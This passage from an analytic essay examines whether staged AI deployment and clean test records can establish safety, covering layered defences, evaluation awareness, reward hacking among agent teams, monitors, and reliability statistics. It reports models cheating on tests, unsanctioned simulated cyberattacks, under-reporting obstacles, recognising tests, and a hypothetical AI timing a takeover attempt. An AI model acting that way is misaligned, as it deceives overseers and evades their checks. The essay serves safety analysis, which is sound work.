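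His main reason is that powerful AI is very hard to imagine, even for most people who work on it. He compares this to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. Reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, so developers have to show people the AI itself. He predicts that once AI starts to feel powerful, AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

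Sutskever also now thinks of superintelligence as a learner rather than a finished product. He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Deploying it would then involve a period of trial and error, whatever the company did beforehand. He says he would have released such a system gradually even under the original plan.

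Most of these reasons for letting people see AI early would hold even if the technical lessons from one model were useless for the next. But they depend on AI becoming alarming before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between for companies and governments to respond.

Patel made the engineering argument himself, saying he couldn't think of another field in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed the failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. One possible reason is that a plane crash leaves plenty of people alive to investigate it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try concerns a failure that people would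 not survive to investigate.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, draws a more cautious lesson from aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Commercial airlines now have about one fatal accident in every 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100. AI developers won't have 50 years, because Barak thinks the field could go from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Developers also have no single measure of success as clear as whether the plane landed safely, because a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

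Even a well-understood fix can take a long time to spread. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. This is a problem for the fourth premise even if the other three hold, because a developer that can update its own model overnight still can't make hospitals and power companies update their defences.

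Barak is more confident about the third premise. He expects future AIs to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he thinks developers can test safety methods on today's models and expect the results to be relevant later. By the same reasoning, he doubts that a method which shows no sign of working now will work on more powerful systems. He also expects no distinct "AGI moment", and thinks people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. He therefore rejects waiting for an AI scientist to solve safety before anyone deploys powerful AI widely. He thinks AI will already be in use throughout society by the time such a scientist exists.

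Sutskever disagrees with him about the technology. He told Patel that current methods would improve for a while and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI that would matter most. If he is right, the most important systems will differ in kind from today's, and lessons from today's models may carry over less well. Two people can therefore both favour gradual deployment but disagree about the main premise of OpenAI's argument for it.

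### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release of a language model with GPT-2 in 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject of the user's choice. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts or spam. It therefore published only a much smaller version at first, then released larger ones over the next nine months.

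| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Concern about malicious use |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the small version, but many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

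OpenAI gave the larger versions to selected researchers before it published them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. This is how staged release is supposed to work, with evidence from one step informing the decision about the next.

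In August, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It also acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat, so its failure to find misuse was only modest evidence that there was none. By then other groups had released larger models, which weakened the case for holding back. And because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it couldn't withdraw a version after releasing it, only hold back the next one.

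In a 2025 post, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that made sense only under its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

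The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It lists fake news, impersonation and spam as dangers, and doesn't mention a leap to AGI. OpenAI did call the decision an experiment and expected that such concerns might grow, so the caution was partly practice for more powerful models, but people can practise for gradual change as well as sudden change.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 post implied that concerns are alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that developers should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. This mentality also undermines the graded view, because a developer that waits for overwhelming evidence of danger will ignore most of the weaker evidence that gradual deployment is meant to provide.

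Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, likewise defends the caution over GPT-2. He says the concerns look silly now only because everyone knows how things turned out. In February 2019, nobody understood what the full model's effects would be, and many people were demanding that OpenAI release it immediately. He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. Jack Clark, another author of the announcement, drew a different lesson looking back in 2024. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, he warns that the timing, scale and severity of misuse are hard to predict, which is a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

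Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ too much from their predecessors for this. One practical advantage of staging a single model's release, as well as releasing a series of models, is that it makes each change smaller. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as the original GPT, but OpenAI released it in stages, which reduced the increase to two or three times at each step.

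### Layers of defence

Supporters of the graded view don't expect any single safeguard to be perfect. OpenAI follows aviation and nuclear power in stacking several defences, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Barak calls this the "Swiss cheese" approach, because each slice has holes but a stack of slices may have no hole all the way through.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, adds a filter that checks its answers, and monitors users' accounts for suspicious behaviour. Suppose too that each of these layers misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

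0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Three safety layers that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same cases, because the second and third layers then add nothing. The combined failure rate differs by a factor of 100 even though each layer performs equally well in both scenarios when tested alone.

Real systems probably fall in between. The middle column below shows what happens if there are 2% of dangerous cases that no layer can catch. Each layer still misses 10% of dangerous cases overall, and its other misses are independent of those of the other layers.

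| Number of layers | Independent misses | 2% of cases escape every layer | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10% |

If the layers share a small blind spot, a third adds only a little protection and a fourth adds almost none. A developer would then do better to look for a different kind of defence than to add another of the same kind.

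There are good reasons to expect shared blind spots in AI. Developers increasingly use one model to check another, and Patel remarked on how similar language models from different companies are. Sutskever attributed the similarity to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which companies use much the same data. Human testers can share blind spots too. Shah and colleagues recommend that the people who attack a safeguard be separate from those who built it, either another team inside the company or outsiders.

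The percentages are also reliable only if dangerous cases arise more or less at random. An attacker will search for the 2% of cases that nothing catches and then exploit them repeatedly, and a misaligned AI might do the same. Comparisons with aviation can mislead because metal fatigue doesn't adapt to exploit gaps in inspection.

Barak proposes relying more on detection than on refusal. If a model's only defence is to refuse harmful requests, an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until one version works, but if the developer also monitors use, the attacker has to avoid detection on every attempt. For example, a monitor that catches just one harmful request in ten would miss someone who made 50 of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), if its misses were independent. A developer can also set a monitor to flag more requests than a filter would block, since investigating an innocent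 user harms the product less than refusing to answer. But detection helps only if someone can act on the alert before the harm is done, and it doesn't work on models with open weights.

### When small steps have large consequences

A steady rise in capability could still have sudden effects. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a single-author essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that "continuous" progress in AI forecasting means only progress that follows its past trend, which need not be slow. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s. The essay argues that being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make it safe.

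This objection works better against OpenAI than against Google DeepMind, whose researchers say they assume nothing about calendar time. But their solution is to have AI help with safety research, and the essay objects to that as well. Nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve alignment, because that would itself require a solution to alignment. An AI capable enough to solve alignment may also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where those two thresholds are or how far apart. OpenAI admits that using AI to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". In 2023 it said that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

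The essay concludes that a company which thinks its product could kill everyone should have to show that it won't, and should stop racing to build it until it has. Brundage asks for much less, only that developers act on warning signs before they have overwhelming evidence of danger. Neither demand depends on believing that AI will advance in a sudden leap.

The second premise fails if capability increases continuously but its consequences do not. Water behind a dam may rise by a centimetre a day for months without doing harm, then flood the valley on the day it reaches the top. An engineer can measure the height of the dam, but nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to overpower everyone else. A model slightly more capable than the last could be the first whose failure people would not survive, even if every test score had risen exactly as forecast.

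The arithmetic of the 20-step task shows how this could happen, and also gives some reason for hope. An AI that got each step of a takeover right 80% of the time would almost certainly fail, and at 99% it would probably succeed. At 90%, it would fail about seven times out of eight, so people would most likely survive the attempt and be warned by it. They would lose that warning if the AI could judge its own chances and waited until they improved. Learning this way would also be dangerous, since about one attempt in eight would end in catastrophe.

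The third premise could fail at the same point. Mowshowitz expects that safety methods may stop working at about the time their failure becomes most dangerous, since greater capability would be a key cause of both. Supporters of the graded view have partly avoided this problem by leaving the most extreme systems for later. Shah and colleagues, for example, aim to cover AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and defer new risks from superintelligence to future work. They also say that developers can't wait for the most severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. For those harms, even supporters of the graded view have to rely on tests, lesser failures and foresight.

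Barak instead replies that consequences depend on capability relative to others, not on any absolute level. With its present weapons, including more than 50 nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state because others are stronger. Similarly, he argues, a hostile superintelligence could do great harm without destroying humanity, as long as well-behaved AIs had more resources. He agrees that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

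In Barak's view, defences can keep up as AIs get stronger, because stronger AIs can also be used for defence. That would make the second premise much more plausible, but only if the defending AIs stay on people's side when the hostile one does not. They are in effect another layer of protection, which would fail if they shared the hostile AI's flaws.

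## Does safety become more complicated as AI grows more capable?

Barak's expectation that defences can keep up is easier to accept if making AI safe takes much the same work from one model to the next. Many researchers think the work gets harder, but they make three separate claims that people often confuse: that the same failure does more damage in a more capable system, that more capable systems fail in new ways, and that evidence from older systems stops applying.

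A faster car illustrates the difference. Brake failure does more damage at 100 km/h than at 50. The car can also slide on a film of water, which rarely happens at low speed. And buyers can no longer learn much about the crashes they are likely to have from a crash test at 50 km/h. Better brakes would reduce the damage, but they wouldn't stop the car from sliding or bring the crash test up to date.

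If only the stakes rise, a developer can in principle add more of the protection it already has. If a failure would do ten times as much damage, failures have to be ten times rarer for the average harm to stay the same. One more safety layer that misses only 10% of dangerous cases would achieve this, unless it tends to miss the same cases as the other layers. The developer may then need a new kind of defence, even though the failure itself hasn't changed.

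### Longer tasks

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it. But companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out tasks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that agents now work through long tasks with growing autonomy. Developers can't yet guarantee that these agents will always behave as intended.

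Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do something its user doesn't want. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unwanted. On a 20-step task, the chance of at least one unwanted step is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. On a 2,000-step task, it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The agent is no worse at any single step, but the developer would have to make unwanted steps about 100 times rarer to get back to 2%.

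Real agents are more likely to go wrong when they get stuck, so their errors aren't random. AISI saw this when a model facing an accidentally unsolvable test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing system. A more persistent agent is more useful on hard tasks, but it may also be less likely to stop when it should. But a long task also gives a monitor more chances to notice a problem, and most unwanted steps are minor. The calculation shows why an error rate that was low enough for earlier tasks may be too high for current ones, but it doesn't show how often those errors do serious harm.

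### Skills that serve both defence and attack

Some failures are impossible until a model has the skill for them. A model that can't find security flaws in a well-built network is no help to someone trying to break into one. Once it can, attackers and defenders both gain, so a developer who removes the skill to stop attackers also takes it from defenders.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a recent test of this skill. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its design for security, and planted no way in, so a model had to find a route the builders hadn't intended. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks so that the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports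 that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solved the test in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

This is strong evidence that the skill exists, though one simulated network can't show how many real ones are vulnerable. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, judging that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules, a level above "High". Zvi Mowshowitz reports this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), his review of the model's system card (the developer's account of its abilities, risks and safeguards).

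So far the danger is misuse, but the same skill also changes what a misaligned model can do. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, to complete a cybersecurity test and nothing more. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so its actions could not affect a real computer. GPT-6 Astra made a range of attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the result measures what the model attempts, not what would get past the filters in normal use.

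An agent that goes too far in pursuit of a goal is a familiar problem. A weak model might edit a file that the user wanted to keep, but a model that can break into computers might attack somebody. This makes it hard to distinguish an old failure with higher stakes from a new kind of failure, and a developer may need to prepare for both.

### Agents in groups

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but companies have begun to use teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a team. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid registered the 17 experiments in advance and ran them on about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of one of six models.

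Each agent got a programming problem and several tests to check its code. The expected answer in one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the bad test, or submit correct code and fail. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer whenever that was needed to pass the bad test.

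Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
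|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row matters most for safety because monitors are meant to catch cheats. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent result for a monitor tested by itself. But about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system accepted the cheat.

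Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Part of the effect came from the instructions rather than the team. In the first round, before agents could see their teammates' work, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which told them that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A small change in the setting can therefore undo good behaviour even when agents haven't seen others cheat. Seeing a teammate cheat may have shown agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly,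 as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed.

The experiments cover only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the bad test every time, although Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

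Safety becomes more complicated as AI grows more capable because people hand more work to teams of agents, and agents that are safe alone may not be safe together. A developer that tests each agent only on its own therefore won't know whether the agents are safe in the teams where people plan to use them. The results don't show that more capable models are easier to lead astray, since GPT-4.1, a much older model, went from cheating 9% of the time to 86% after seeing one accepted cheat.

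### When old evidence stops counting

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in real use. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Similarly, drivers who slow down for a speed camera make the road look safer in the camera's records than it is.

Suppose a model does something forbidden in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If a developer runs 1,000 test tasks and the model recognises none of them, the developer should see about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognises 90% of them, only the other 100 tasks can produce a failure, and the chance of seeing none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it recognises 99%, only ten tasks can produce a failure, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 90%. The test results improve as the model gets better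 at recognising tests, even though its behaviour in real use stays the same.

OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading. He could be right, but the scores don't establish it, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without evaluation awareness. Even so, the same scores are weaker evidence of safety when a model is more aware of being tested.

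Reading a model's written reasoning can help testers interpret its behaviour. But two 2026 papers find that models are becoming able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down: AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues).

Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Once a model solves a test every time, the test can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. The developer then has to build a harder test, which may take longer than training the next model.

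Evidence that one model is safe may not hold for its successor, even when the successor has no greater ability to cause harm. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a group that works on preventing biological disasters, gives an example. GPT-6 Astra had refused to help people evade biological screening, even with the separate filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although SecureBio found no distinct jump in its biological abilities.

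But SecureBio also found the fault before OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17. It got access on October 26, reported its first findings on October 30, and received updated versions of the model on November 6. The version that OpenAI supplied in response to the finding refused every request. The versions with all their normal safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer layer of safeguards worked even while the inner layer was missing. The episode supports the hope behind the graded view that developers can find and fix faults before they matter, provided that someone repeats the old tests on each new model.

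### Reasons to expect it to get easier

More capable models can also be easier to make safe, because a less capable model may do harm simply by misunderstanding its instructions. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that oversteps less but reports less fully is safer in one way but harder to supervise, so a single score can't capture the comparison.

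Researchers have become more optimistic about whether AI can understand what people want. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 leading AI scientists were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to grasp human values. Systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Language models learn a good deal about human values from the huge quantities of human writing they are trained on. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. But an AI could understand human values without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand what people want and still cheat them.

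Safeguards have improved too. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025. They still broke every system they tested, and a few hours of work is a serious obstacle to a casual user but not to a determined group.

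AI can also do some of the safety work. Researchers are developing ways for weaker but trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that the basic methods have worked better than he expected, but he expects much to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman yet. Both the encouraging and the discouraging results therefore come from models less capable than those that worry researchers most.

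### The safety tax

These trends all affect the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make an AI safe at a given level of capability. If a model takes 1,000 person-years to build and another 200 to make acceptably safe, the tax is 200 person-years. The tax depends on how much risk people will accept. It rises when failures become more damaging, because safeguards have to be more reliable. It also rises when new kinds of failure need new safeguards, and when old safety evidence no longer applies and developers have to redo the work. Better understanding of human intentions lowers the tax, as do safety methods that work on many models.

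Whether safety work keeps up depends on how steadily the amount needed grows, as well as on how large it is. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two cases. In both, a developer can do 100 units of safety work on its first model, and 50% more on each later model than on the one before, as it hires more people and gets more help from AI. In the slow case, the work needed starts at 60 units and grows by 30% per generation. The jump case is identical until the fourth generation, when the work needed becomes five times what it is in the slow case, perhaps because the model recognises most tests.

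| Generation | Safety work the developer can do | Work needed if the tax rises slowly | Work needed if the tax jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 150 | 78 | 78 |
| 3 | 225 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 338 | 132 | 659 |
| 5 | 506 | 171 | 857 |

If the tax rises slowly, the developer gets further ahead with every generation. If it jumps, the developer can do only about half the work needed on the fourth model, and at the same rates of growth it doesn't catch up until the ninth. It could close the gap by spending about twice as long on the fourth model, but it would have to know that the jump had happened. The first three generations look the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from a good record with early models which case it is in.

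*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, leans towards something like the slow case. It expects AI safety to depend on many layers of precautions, as safety does in most fields, and argues that superhuman AI would probably raise the stakes and make the job much harder, but not completely different. People who expect a jump tend to think that much of today's work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that success needs a breakthrough few researchers are looking for.

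The essay also estimates that all work on AI safety so far amounts to between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. These are rough estimates from AI models, which disagreed a good deal, so they only indicate scale. The essay guesses that the work on alignment is 10% to 20% done and, at the present rate, won't be finished before superintelligence arrives. So even if the effort needed for safety grows without sudden jumps, it may be too much for the time available.

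The tax might also rise and then fall. An AI about as capable as a person would struggle to build up enough power of its own to threaten humanity. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, people and earlier AIs may have worked out reliable ways to build safe systems. The tax would then be highest in between, when AI is somewhat smarter than people and the methods for controlling it are still new. During this period, AI might also speed up its own development more than it speeds up safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise expects problems to be especially likely as AI overtakes humans in power, because it will have many more options, including hiding what it does.

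Developers also have to be willing to spend money on safety. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. By his estimate, they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

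## How much can tests and trouble-free use prove?

Russell thinks an AI system would have to be millions of times safer, but nobody could say that one was without knowing how often it fails. The usual evidence is a clean record, meaning that the model passes all its tests or that thousands of customers use it for months without serious problems. Staged release relies heavily on such records, because developers normally widen access when the last stage has gone well. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves, and it is less than most people expect.

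### The rule of three

Suppose a model does n tasks, each with the same unknown chance p of a serious failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, a developer can ask how large p could be before such a run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

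p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

For example, 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does ten million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero.

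The rule has an awkward consequence for staged release. If N uses pass without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/N. If the next stage is k times as large, it has kN uses, so the number of failures there could be as high as

(3/N) × kN = 3k.

N cancels out. The table shows what happens to a developer that widens access tenfold each time.

| Clean uses so far | Highest failure rate the record allows | Uses in the next stage | Failures the record allows there |
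|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 million | 30 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 100 million | 30 |

The developer learns more and more about the failure rate, but always faces up to 30 failures in the next stage.

Staging is still very useful if people can tolerate a single failure. Suppose a model wrongly deletes a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. If the developer released it to everyone at ten million tasks a day, about 1,000 people would lose files on the first day. If the developer started with a stage of 1,000 tasks and then one of 10,000, it would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing the fault by the end of the second stage, and it could then stop the release after one or two people had lost files.

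The first failure comes after about 10,000 tasks on average, with or without stages. Staging prevents the failures that would have followed it. If the first failure is a catastrophe that nobody can recover from, there are no later ones to prevent, and staging only delays it. The delay may still be valuable if milder failures give a warning in the meantime, as supporters of the graded view expect.

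A developer could use a clean record to guard against even one failure only by taking very small steps. To bring 3k down to 0.01, k has to be 1/300, so the next stage would have to be 300 times smaller than the record behind it. A company that wants more customers will take large steps instead.

### Adding what people already believe

The rule of three ignores everything the developer knew before the tests. Bayesian statistics includes it, by starting with a belief about the failure rate and revising that belief as results come in. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

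∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so 10,000 clean tests give roughly even odds of another 10,000 clean ones. If the next stage is ten times as large as the record, the chance that it will be clean is only about 1 in 11. As with the rule of three, the result depends almost entirely on the size of the next stage relative to the record.

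*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same even odds for software that runs continuously. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without one, if we know nothing else about it.

This is arguably far too pessimistic. A uniform prior implies, before any tests, that a model will fail at half its tasks on average, and nobody would consider releasing a model they thought was that bad. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers usually know something beforehand, but they point out how strong that knowledge must be. If engineers need software with even odds of running for a million hours without failure and can test it for only a thousand, they must essentially believe it is that reliable before they start testing.

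Such a belief could come from a company's past success. By the same formula, if a development method has worked n times out of n, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first eight models were all safe could therefore be 90% confident about the ninth. The remaining 10% is a large chance of failure when the risk is catastrophic, and the estimate assumes that the ninth model is the same sort of thing as the first eight.

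### Why engineers can't test their way to certainty

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, for which regulators required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict standard is reasonable because if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that just meets it, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

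In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

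Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from data on an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

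Progress in debugging slows because the most troublesome faults show up first, leaving ones that rarely appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure, so a developer that keeps patching its product can't simply add up the failure-free hours from before and after each patch.

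Regulators have handled this problem differently. Civil aviation regulators kept the billion-hour target but approved software on evidence of good engineering practice, without a number for how often it fails. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The nuclear approach seems more honest, because it relies on the rest of the plant to make up for what nobody can prove about the software.

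Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the tests themselves, particularly whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

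AI developers have the same problem, because they can easily run a million tests but often need another model to mark them. If the marker catches only a share d of the failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(dn). With a marker that catches one failure in ten, a million clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 30 in a million, the same as 100,000 clean results with a perfect marker. Users are imperfect markers too, since a customer who doesn't notice an error in a contract won't report it.

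### Carrying confidence from one stage to the next

Companies do start small and expand, and they seem to learn something useful by doing so. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out when this practice is justified, using driverless vehicles as their example. Their method requires only one prior belief from the assessor, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident, and it assumes the worst about everything else.

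Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's software has no dangerous fault, and the vehicles then complete a trial without an accident. The company wants the next stage to be five times as large. In the worst case, a fault is rare enough to have caused no accident in the trial but common enough to cause one in the next stage. Such a fault has a 69% chance of causing no accident in the trial, but only about a 16% chance of causing none in the next stage. The accident-free trial lowers the probability that this fault exists from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying 7% by the 84% chance that the fault would cause an accident in the next stage gives a 6% chance of an accident. The company can therefore be 94% confident that the next stage will be free of accidents, compared with about 17% under the uniform prior.

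The gain comes largely from the prior belief. The table shows, for different step sizes, how confident the assessor must be beforehand that the system is faultless.

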